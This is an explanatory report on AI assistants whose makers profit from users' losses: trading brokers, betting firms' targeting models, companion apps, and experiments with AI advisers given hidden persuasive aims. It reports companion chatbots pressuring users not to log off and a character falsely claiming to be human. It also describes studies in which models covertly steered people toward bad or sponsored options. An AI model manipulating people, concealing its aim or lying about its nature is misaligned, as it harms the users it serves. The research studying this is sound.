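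| What the broker hedges | Profit from Ann | Profit from Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither client | $2,500 | −$1,500 | $1,000 |
| Both clients | $300 | $300 | $600 |
| Only Ben | $2,500 | $300 | $2,800 |
| Only Ann | $300 | −$1,500 | −$1,200 |

Sorting both clients correctly nearly triples the broker's profit compared with hedging neither. If the broker classifies each client correctly with probability *q*, its expected profit from the pair is 4,000*q* − 1,200 dollars. This exceeds the profit from hedging neither client once *q* is above 55%, and each further percentage point adds $40.

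It takes brokers a long time to learn from trading records which clients are likely to win. A client who wins 55% of trades in the long run has about a 50% chance of winning five or fewer of the first ten. By the time the record is clear, many clients will have left. A conversation could help much sooner. A client who asks what leverage means is probably not a skilled trader, and one who asks about delays in the broker's price feed might be trying to exploit them.

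Sorting gives the broker the strongest interest in the losses of the clients it considers weakest, who may be the ones who most need an assistant's help. It doesn't by itself change what Ann loses, but it makes a firm's overall hedging figure less reassuring, because a broker that hedges 70% of its total exposure might hedge none of Ann's.

Little public evidence shows how individual brokers sort clients. *Your Next Toxic Flow Might Be Artificial* (Koltsova, 2026), written by a marketer, gives a partial view from the dealing desk, where staff manage the broker's risk. It mainly concerns AI agents that exploit weaknesses in a broker's prices. Dealers who spot these agents can flag the accounts, widen spreads or change how they execute the trades. Koltsova observes that ordinary clients "overtrade after losses", and that their inconsistency makes a large group of them easier to manage. An AI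 agent that helped clients trade with more discipline could therefore make them less profitable for a broker that doesn't hedge.

Software vendors also offer AI tools to the staff who make these decisions. Finance Magnates' *Your Bourse Opens Trade Server to AI Prompts* describes a tool that lets a broker's risk and dealing teams query data and start actions through an AI assistant. A similar tool for brokers from Leverate, launched in July 2026, connects assistants to customer records and trading data. If those records include chat histories, an employee could ask for a list of clients who have mentioned winning back losses and still have money in their accounts. Leverate doesn't advertise this use, and no named broker is known to use clients' chats to decide what to hedge.

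Clients can't easily find out whether their broker profits when they lose. IG says it hedges the exposure left after matching clients' trades, and iFOREX uses no external hedging, but the ThinkMarkets and Capital.com announcements about AI don't mention hedging. Even regulators can have trouble assessing how firms manage their risk. ASIC found this harder to do because some Australian issuers had failed to report trades with the firms they hedged with. After its review, 11 issuers reported such trades, or the collateral behind them.

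### Betting firms and the customers who lose

Bookmakers and online casinos also profit when customers lose. The evidence that they use AI to find losing customers is stronger than the evidence that brokers do, but it concerns models that decide who gets a promotion, not assistants that talk to customers.

The most detailed account is about DraftKings, a large US betting company. In 2023 it used a model to score online casino players on their expected losses from each promotion and gave the highest scorers priority for bonuses, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in *NYT: DraftKings Scored Customers by Expected Losses and Shelved a Harm Model* (Tupikova, 2026). Both that summary and Landes's *DraftKings Allegedly Used AI to Target Bonus Bets* report that the company shelved a separate effort to detect customers at risk. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers'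 Misery* (2026) says former employees spoke to the newspaper on the record, which makes the account more credible than one based on anonymous sources.

A model like this could target people with gambling problems even if nobody intended it to. If a $50 bonus leads one customer to lose an extra $30 and another to lose an extra $400, the company loses $20 on the first and makes $350 on the second, so the model learns to favour customers like the second. Some of them will be wealthy people who enjoy betting, and others will be people who can't stop. The model's objective doesn't distinguish between these groups unless its designers make it do so, which is why shelving the risk-detection work matters.

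A proposed class action by customers in Massachusetts federal court alleges that DraftKings uses AI to identify vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose, then sends them promotions to get them to bet more, according to Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*. State officials were considering oversight at the time, ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI Gambling Promotions Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Baltimore had already sued DraftKings and FanDuel in April 2025. The AI Incident Database's *FanDuel* page says the city accuses them of using machine learning, personalised promotions and VIP programmes to exploit people who showed signs of gambling problems. Neither case is known to have produced a ruling that the allegations are true.

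In a letter to FanDuel, the Office of US Senator Blumenthal (2026) also asked whether the company ever aims VIP offers at customers who are on a losing streak or seem to be cutting back. It asked how many customers had tried to close their accounts or bet less and received special offers instead. These questions don't establish that FanDuel does these things, but they are worth asking brokers too.

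For *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026), Pearson, a reporter, tested DraftKings from the outside by copying the betting patterns of a problem gambler, and lost $10,000. The day after Pearson lost $1,800 on basketball in one night, DraftKings sent an email inviting Pearson to become a VIP. The company sent its first "responsible gaming" prompt after a week, because the law required it and not because of the betting. DraftKings has argued that its safeguards are adequate.

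One account isn't enough to tell whether an AI model, a simple rule or an employee chose Pearson for the invitation. A researcher could learn more by opening many accounts and placing the same bets on each, while varying one thing, such as whether the customer tells the firm's chat assistant about money troubles. If the customers who mentioned money troubles then got more offers, the messages would be the likely cause. Researchers could test brokers the same way.

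### No finding yet against a broker's assistant

No regulator or court appears to have found that a broker's AI assistant steered clients into losses. According to Chmiel, no regulator had written rules specifically for AI agents that trade retail accounts as of June 2026.

The lack of a finding is only weak evidence that the assistants are harmless. Most of the products that connect to live accounts are less than a year old, and enforcement is slow. In 2009 FXCM hired the trader who would bet against its clients, and the CFTC didn't penalise the firm until 2017. Bridgewise's test suggests that an assistant can make clients trade considerably more, but only the unnamed broker can currently say whether those clients ended up poorer.

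## Companion apps that earn from time and attachment

Unlike a broker, the maker of a companion app has no client accounts that show whether its product leaves people worse off. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes a companion chatbot as an AI product built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship rather than a task to finish. The character may be a friend, a romantic partner or a figure from fiction, and some users talk to theirs for years.

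### How the apps earn money

Companion apps earn mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six widely used apps. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried adverts, and every app except Flourish sold premium extras. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with both a commercial and a stated public purpose.

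| Source of income | What brings in more | Use the person might not endorse on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Each further month before the user cancels | Paying for another month because cancelling feels like abandoning someone |
| Paid messages and features | Each purchase | Buying more than planned in the middle of an emotional conversation |
| Advertising | Each further minute on the app | Chatting until 2 a.m. after deciding to sleep at midnight |
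| Data | Each disclosure that an advertiser or buyer values | Telling a "friend" secrets that the firm later sells |

A flat subscription rewards a firm for making users reluctant to cancel, while adverts and paid messages reward it for keeping them talking. Take a hypothetical app that charges $10 a month and spends 0.2 cents generating each reply. A subscriber who gets 100 replies a day leaves the firm $4 a month, while one who gets 200 costs it $2 more than they pay. If the app were free and earned 0.3 cents in advertising per reply, the second user would be twice as profitable as the first.

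A devoted audience doesn't guarantee a profit either. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.ai, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company describes its user base as "large and engaged" but says high costs, possible litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators contributed to its lack of cash. According to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), the company was still burning cash even after changes that made the product worse.

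The bankruptcy has also shown that users' conversations are an asset. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, one bidder offered $10 million for a package that includes the app and its chat histories, and the deal depends on transferring those records without asking users again.

### How far the comparison with brokers goes

A companion app, like a firm that profits from user losses, can gain by obstructing someone who wants to leave. Spot Option's scripts for salespeople covered how to answer clients who wanted to withdraw money, and a companion app can put similar pressure on a user who wants to log off or cancel.

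The comparison is weaker on money, which is why time and attachment came last in the earlier ranking of incentives. A companion app earns the same $10 whether it improves a subscriber's life or makes it worse. Unlike a binary option, an hour of conversation has no built-in loss. Many users say they benefit, and De Freitas and colleagues, who are critical of the apps, accept that companions can relieve loneliness.

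Long hours alone are not evidence of harm. The conflict of interest concerns the time that users would cut if they thought about it calmly, because the firm earns from that time too.

### What the apps reply to "goodbye"

A goodbye is a good moment to study because the user has just stated a wish to stop. De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations from three chatbots, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations.

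The researchers had an AI model, GPT-4o, play the user. After it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply put emotional pressure on the user. None of Flourish's replies did, compared with 37.4% across the other five apps. The share was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai.

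The researchers then measured how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers built. Each participant said goodbye and got either a neutral reply or one of five kinds of pressure copied from the apps. In another, 1,137 adults read one such exchange and rated how strongly they intended to stop using the app, from 0 to 100.

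| Reply to the goodbye | Share of pressuring replies in the real apps | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hinting at something more to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing or forbidding ("No, you're not going") | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
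| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleading ("I need you!") | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

The hint worked best. People who got it stayed about six times as long as those who got a neutral goodbye and sent about 16 times as many messages, slightly more than the "up to 14×" in the paper's summary. They stayed out of curiosity rather than greater enjoyment. The hint also didn't make people more inclined to quit the app, so a firm could use it with little risk of driving users away. Pleading and grabbing kept people for less time and put many of them off.

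The hint added 82 seconds per goodbye. A user who said goodbye once a day and reacted the same way every time would spend about eight more hours a year on the app. But each participant saw the hint only once, and its effect might wear off with repetition.

These experiments are better evidence of how people react than of what the firms intended. The participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they gave up less by staying than someone who has to get up for work would. The researchers also didn't see the apps' system prompts or training rewards.

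The mix of tactics doesn't look carefully optimised. If the firms had tuned their replies to keep people longest, the hint should have been the most common tactic, but pleading, which annoys users, was more common. Some of the pressure may come from role-play characters that stay in character whatever the user types. When Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked a Character.ai character in November 2026 whether it was human, it replied, "Yes, I am." Still, a firm that knows its characters are clingy and leaves them that way profits from this behaviour, whatever the cause.

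### Trials of heavy use and loneliness

The largest trial found growing attachment but no gain in well-being. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. The warmer versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

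In the trial, 23% of participants showed a pattern that Kirk and colleagues call wanting the AI more while liking it less. The warm versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics instead of politics. The pattern isn't a diagnosis, and participants' sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. But the trial suggests that a firm could create attachment unintentionally by choosing the model people prefer in a first conversation, because that model's appeal tends to fade while the attachment remains.

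The evidence on real companion users covers a longer period but can't establish cause. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, and less time with other people accounted for most of that association. The link was weak. Users whose initial use was one standard deviation heavier had well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, through continued use. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they couldn't tell whether chatbot use reduced that time or lonely people turned to chatbots because they had little company. Nearly 63% of the original group dropped out, largely because they had left the recruitment platform.

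Other trials have found a benefit or no effect. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, the app that didn't pressure departing users to stay. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among people who had the app. Negative feelings didn't change. This suggests that an app can help lonely people without pressuring them to stay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming.

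In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, whose members also saw more people in person, but emotional state and broader well-being didn't change. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result is weak evidence about companion apps, but the same design would work for studying them.

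### What regulators have done so far

Most official action concerns children, privacy and age checks. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they monitor and limit the harm that companion chatbots may do to children and teenagers. The FTC (2025) also asked how the companies "monetize user engagement", which is directly relevant to the conflict of interest. The orders are for a study, not an enforcement case, and the agency doesn't appear to have published any findings. Its October 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic are about safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

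California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. It also lets people sue without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). New York and Connecticut have their own laws. Italy fined Replika's maker €5 million under data protection law, partly over its age checks, so the decision doesn't settle whether emotional pressure on adults is lawful.

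Character.ai faces the most immediate pressure. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that families have sued the company, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms, but a settlement doesn't establish fault.

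On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court that any buyer of Character.ai or its data must meet nine conditions. These include checking users' ages effectively, removing characters that pose as therapists, and not training models on chats beyond what users agreed to (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). Users had declared themselves under 18 on 2.1 million US accounts. The company proposed a sale hearing for 24 November, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) says the company will wind down the platform if no bid allows the platform to continue.

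App stores can act faster than courts. Apple will require an 18+ rating for companion apps that offer romantic or sexual interactions by 12 January 2027, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). Ambrose opposes blanket bans and age verification, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

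Little of this would change how a companion app replies when an adult says goodbye. A duty of loyalty might change it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that a firm can breach such a duty by optimising for engagement, even if no user is harmed.

### What could replace a loss rate

A regulator that wanted a figure comparable to a broker's loss rate would need a better measure than hours of use, as two invented users show. Ruth, who is 70 and rarely leaves home, chats for three hours a day. She spends the $20 a month she planned to spend, sees her sister every Sunday, and would make the same choice again after thinking it over calmly. Tom chats for only 40 minutes a day but has tried to cancel three times.

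Counting hours of use would flag Ruth and miss Tom. Zhao and colleagues found that participants' daily hours of AI use didn't predict how much less lonely they felt after they stopped. The measures below work better, but each can give wrong results.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for Ruth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regretted use | The share of chat time that users, asked the next day, wish they had spent differently | Close to zero | Very attached users may not admit regret, even to themselves |
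| Failed attempts to leave | The share of goodbyes or cancellations that users reverse, minus the share after a neutral reply | Low, if she would have stayed anyway | Counts people who were glad to stay |
| Spending over a limit | The amount spent above a limit the user set in advance | Zero | Misses free apps, and firms can suggest high limits |
| Wanting more while liking less | Changes in both ratings over several months | Not flagged while she still enjoys the chats | Novelty also fades in good friendships |
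| Effect of a break | The change in well-being when randomly chosen users stop for some weeks | A fall, which counts as a benefit of the app | Early distress could be a sign of dependence |

Failed attempts to leave, in which a user says goodbye but keeps chatting, are probably the best thing to measure first, because the firm already has the records and can choose at random which users get a neutral reply. Suppose 40% of users keep chatting after the app's usual reply to a goodbye, compared with 15% after a neutral one. With 1,000 goodbyes in each group, the standard error of that 25-point gap is about two points. If the usual reply is a hint that a user enjoys following up, this measure would wrongly count her as having failed to leave, so the firm should also ask a random sample of users who stayed, the next day, whether they were glad they did.

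A break trial comes closer to measuring harm, but it needs more people. With a single survey at the end, a researcher would need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. A large app has enough users, but the most attached may refuse to take part. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. Ruth and Tom might both demand much more, Ruth because she values the app and Tom because he can't stop. Researchers couldn't tell them apart by price alone, so they should also ask, some weeks into the break, how much of their earlier use each person wants to resume.

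## Whether people discount advice from an adviser with an interest

Regret surveys and break trials detect harm after it has happened. Users could also protect themselves beforehand by giving less weight to advice from someone who has something to gain. In experiments, people usually discount such advice much less than economists have calculated a perfectly rational listener would.

### An adviser with a small bias

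The standard model comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser knows a fact that a listener needs, and can send any message about it without penalty. The listener can't check the message but knows exactly what the adviser wants, and then decides what to do.

Suppose a client is deciding what share of their savings to put into a risky fund. The best share is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and only the adviser knows it. The client's loss is the square of the gap between the share they invest and the best share. The adviser's loss is the square of the gap between the share the client invests and the adviser's target, which is higher than the best share by an amount *b*, the bias. If *b* is 0.05 and the best share is 40%, the adviser wants the client to invest 45%.

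The adviser can't credibly name an exact figure. If the client believed it, the adviser would say 45% when the truth was 40%. A client who expected this would subtract five points, so the adviser would add more, and so on. A vaguer message can still be believable. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", and switches from one to the other when the best share is *t*. A client who hears "low" invests the middle of the lower range, *t*/2, and one who hears "high" invests the middle of the upper range, (1 + *t*)/2. When the best share is exactly *t*, the adviser must have no preference between the two messages, so the adviser's target has to lie halfway between the two investments:

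*t* + *b* = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*

Suppose the adviser wants the client to invest 5 percentage points more than is best for the client. The adviser then says "low" when the best share is below 40% and "high" when it is above, and the client invests 20% after "low" and 70% after "high". The adviser would not keep to a cutoff of 50%, because the client would then invest 25% after "low" and 75% after "high". An adviser who knew that the best share was 48% would want 53%, which is closer to 75% than to 25%, and would say "high" when the honest answer was "low".

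| Bias (*b*) | Adviser switches at | Client invests after "low" / "high" | Average loss compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 25% / 75% | 75% lower |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 20% / 70% | 72% lower |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 10% / 60% | 48% lower |
| 0.20 | 0.1 | 5% / 55% | 27% lower |
| 0.25 or more | – | 50% whatever the adviser says | No change |

A slightly biased adviser is therefore well worth listening to. At a bias of 0.05, the adviser could use three messages and be believed, though not four. Once the bias reaches 1/4, the adviser would say "high" whatever the truth, so the client learns nothing.

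### An adviser who gains what the listener loses

A broker that takes the other side of every trade has interests directly opposed to the client's. Suppose the broker knows whether gold will rise or fall, and the client bets on the direction, winning $100 from the broker if right and paying it $100 if wrong. The broker would name the wrong direction if it expected the client to follow its advice, and the right one if it expected the client to do the opposite.

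In the general case, let *v* be the best average result the client can get using only what they already know. The client can ignore the advice, so they won't accept less than *v*. The adviser can say the same thing whatever the truth is, which gives the client no information and limits them to *v*. Every dollar the client gains comes from the adviser, so the adviser won't accept a conversation that leaves the client with more than *v*. The client therefore ends up with exactly *v*, and the advice is worth nothing to either side.

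An adviser who gains when a client loses can profit from giving advice only if the client doesn't know about the conflict or underestimates it. Suppose a trade gains $100 if the client picks the right direction and loses $100 otherwise, and that honest advisers always name the right direction while conflicted ones always name the wrong one. A client who thinks nine in ten advisers are honest expects to gain an average of $80 by following the advice. If only three in ten are in fact honest, following it loses an average of $40. This helps explain why SpotFN and FXCM, the two brokers that secretly profited from client losses, advertised that their interests matched their clients'.

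In practice, brokers can't reliably predict gold, but the argument also applies when a binary options broker advises a client to keep betting. A client who understood the odds would ignore that advice.

#### Mixed interests

Few brokers have interests entirely opposed to their clients', so how much a client should discount a broker's advice depends on the question as well as on the firm. If a broker hedges fully and earns only fees, a rational client could take its view on gold at face value but ignore its view on whether to trade at all.

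*Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz 2025) models a firm that recommends products to "picky" and "flexible" consumers. If few enough consumers are picky, the firm profits most from recommendations that are only partly informative. Advice can thus be biased but still useful when the firm's interests partly overlap with the consumer's.

The argument that an opponent's advice is worthless also applies only to statements the client can't check. If a broker's assistant says "the fee on this trade is $50" and the client can look up the fee, the statement is useful even if the broker hopes the client will lose.

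#### Repeated dealings

A broker that misleads a client may lose that client's future business. Suppose it earns *g* a quarter from a client it advises honestly and *G* from one it misleads. Each quarter, a misled client spots the misleading advice with probability *d* and leaves immediately. Otherwise, clients stay for another quarter with probability *s*. The broker can then expect to earn a total of *g*/(1 − *s*) from a client it advises honestly and *G*/(1 − *s*(1 − *d*)) from one it misleads. The table shows how much larger *G* must be than *g* for misleading the client to be more profitable.

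| Chance that the client stays another quarter | Client always spots bad advice | Client spots it one quarter in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2.9 times as much | 1.2 times as much |
| 95% | 20 times as much | 2.9 times as much |

In Australia, about 65% of new CFD clients traded again in the following quarter. If these clients rarely recognise bad advice, misleading them is more profitable for a broker once it earns a fifth more than honest advice. Bad advice is hard to recognise because good trading advice also loses money much of the time. Repeated dealings therefore protect long-standing clients who can judge the advice they get, but do little for beginners.

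### AI advisers with a hidden aim

All this assumes that listeners know the adviser's interest and reason perfectly about it. In several recent experiments, researchers gave an AI adviser an aim and didn't tell participants what it was.

The smallest study, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour and colleagues, 2025), assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden scoring rule that gave it 100 points for steering the person to a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best one. The third had the same rule and a list of psychological tactics. All three also received the person's personality scores.

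Some participants considered a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, and others an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each purchase had one suitable option and three bad ones: a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price and a costly subscription. Participants rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

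For purchases, the odds that a participant rated the option the adviser was pushing above the best one were 5.2 times as high when the adviser had the hidden aim as when it was neutral, and 8.0 times as high when it also had the list of tactics. For emotional problems, the odds were 5.5 and 5.7 times as high. Probabilities rise by smaller factors than odds. If 10% of people would prefer the pushed option after talking to a neutral adviser, odds 5.2 times as high would mean that 37% would prefer it, and odds 8.0 times as high would mean that 47% would.

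Jiang and colleagues note that participants still rated the advisers with hidden aims as helpful. The list of tactics made no clear difference overall, so a simple hidden aim may be enough. But the purchases were imaginary, and participants judged them on behalf of a made-up customer.

#### More manipulation did not mean more influence

A much larger set of experiments, by Google DeepMind researchers on the company's own Gemini 3 Pro, also found that tactics mattered less than one might expect. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering finance, health and public policy. They randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

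- an AI with a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques
- an AI with a covert goal but instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation
- a set of cards with one-sided arguments and no AI

In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a stable fund and a risky one. The AI argued for one of the funds. Participants then received a bonus of about $1, which they could keep or stake on their chosen strategy. Both versions of the AI changed more minds than the cards and got more people to stake some of the bonus. The version with manipulative instructions did better than the other version on only one of the four measures, strengthening a view the person already leaned towards.

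The finance results show influence but not harm, because neither fund was the wrong choice. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows the effect of adding a conversation to slanted written information, not the effect of biased advice on someone who would otherwise have had none.

The AI influenced people most in finance and least in health. In health, the version without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's views. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. A developer that tests a model on American voters may therefore learn little about how it would affect Indian investors.

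Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to count manipulative techniques in the public policy conversations. The techniques appeared in 30.3% of replies from the AI instructed to use them and 8.8% of replies from the AI that was not, yet the two had about the same influence. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less influence, while maligning outsiders and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the AI may, for example, have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, the findings are a reason not to judge an assistant's danger by how often it sounds manipulative.

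#### A choice with a right answer

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports the most useful experiment for the case of brokers, one with a correct answer and real, though tiny, payments. Investors received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods. They decided how much to put into an index fund each period, and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider took 2 units from every contribution and 9% of the final value, and the other took 6 units and 3%.

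For someone who contributes 45 units, the first provider is better, because 43 × 0.91 is 39.1 and 39 × 0.97 is 37.8. For someone who contributes 100, the second is better, by 91.2 to 89.2. The index affects both funds equally, so which provider is better for an investor doesn't depend on the market. The researchers had either a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or a human adviser promote one provider chosen at random.

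| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% | – |
| Human without training | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |
| AI, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| AI, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |

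The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than untrained people, who earned a £2.50 commission if they succeeded. Its lead over professionals is less certain because only 200 investors talked to a professional. Longer conversations don't explain the chatbot's advantage, since investors most often sent only one message to either kind of adviser.

Financial knowledge gave people little protection against bad advice. Investors who contributed at least 67 units tended to be more financially literate, and 88% of them chose the better provider without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Among those who contributed less, only 28% chose the better provider without advice, but 74% to 86% did when a chatbot promoted it. Ignoring every assistant would therefore also leave people worse off, especially those who find these choices difficult.

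### Telling people about the conflict

The two AI rows in the table also show the effect of disclosure. The researchers told investors who used the bank's chatbot that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. This didn't measurably weaken the chatbot's influence. When it promoted the worse provider, 35.2% of investors still chose the better one, compared with 34.4% for the neutral chatbot. The margin of error on that difference is about eight percentage points either way, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from disclosure but not a modest one.

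According to the theory, investors should have ignored the recommendation completely. The researchers picked the promoted provider at random, so the recommendation revealed nothing about which provider was better. If everyone had ignored it, about 64% would have chosen well in both cases, instead of 90% and 35%.

That standard is a little unfair, because investors didn't know that the researchers had picked at random. They also didn't know which choice earned the bank money, so they couldn't tell in which direction to discount the advice. University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) quotes Herweg as saying that transparency about the use of AI is "not enough". The experiment supports this for a vague notice that the bank has an interest, but a specific one, such as "the bank earns £2.50 if you choose this provider", might work better.

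#### Labels on the sponsored option

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a more specific notice in a book-shopping experiment. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. To measure detection, they calculated what share of the books a person named as promoted really were promoted, and scored people who noticed no bias as zero.

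| How the seller promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

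Putting the sponsored books first had little effect, so the persuasion came from what the chatbot wrote. Labels identified exactly which books the seller wanted to promote, yet more than half of the people who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book. That share was 5.7 percentage points lower than without labels. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a fall of about 12 points.

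The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its aim, but also harder to detect. A seller that cared only about the next sale would do better to promote products openly, while one worried about complaints might prefer the hidden version, which still led people to choose sponsored products nearly twice as often as the search page did.

These choices may not have been bad, because the sponsored books were no worse than the rest. Participants could swap their book for $1. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points in each persuasion condition. People may have liked what the chatbot had sold them, or they may have been reluctant to change their minds.

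#### How disclosure can make human advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that people didn't discount biased advice enough even when they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased. Having warned the client, advisers felt morally freer to exaggerate, and they had a strategic reason to do so because they expected the client to discount what they said.

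Suppose an adviser hides a conflict of interest and overstates the value of a house by $10,000, and the buyer subtracts $2,000 out of general caution. After disclosing the conflict, the adviser overstates the value by $20,000 and the buyer subtracts $8,000. The buyer is more sceptical, but the buyer's estimate is $12,000 too high instead of $8,000.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a follow-up by the same researchers, examined both reasons for exaggerating and again found that disclosure could backfire. In 2013, experiments by Sah and colleagues also found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing could look like an accusation of dishonesty.

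Some experiments, however, suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harmful effects, according to *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020). Cain and Banker are sceptical of studies in which disclosure helped, because disclosure works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A broker's notice that it "may act as counterparty" is far less explicit.

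Some of these problems may not carry over to AI. Adding a disclosure to the terms and conditions doesn't by itself make a model exaggerate, and a user may find it easier to refuse a chatbot than a person. But the operator could respond to a disclosure rule by instructing its assistant to sell more aggressively. The experiments with the bank's chatbot and the book labels didn't let the seller respond this way, so they test only whether people discount the advice enough.

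#### When a profit motive does put people off

By contrast, *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that Farmer and Harding (2026) found that explicit signals of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products recommended by AI, compared with products recommended by a human. Tannenbaum's company has commercial ties to an AI sales agent.

The finding doesn't necessarily contradict the fund and book experiments. People may offer less for a product when they think the seller is greedy, but still pick the product the seller's chatbot recommends when prices are fixed. On a broker's site, the client decides how much to stake as well as which way to bet, so a client who sees the broker's profit motive could still bet the way the assistant suggests but stake less, though nobody appears to have tested this.

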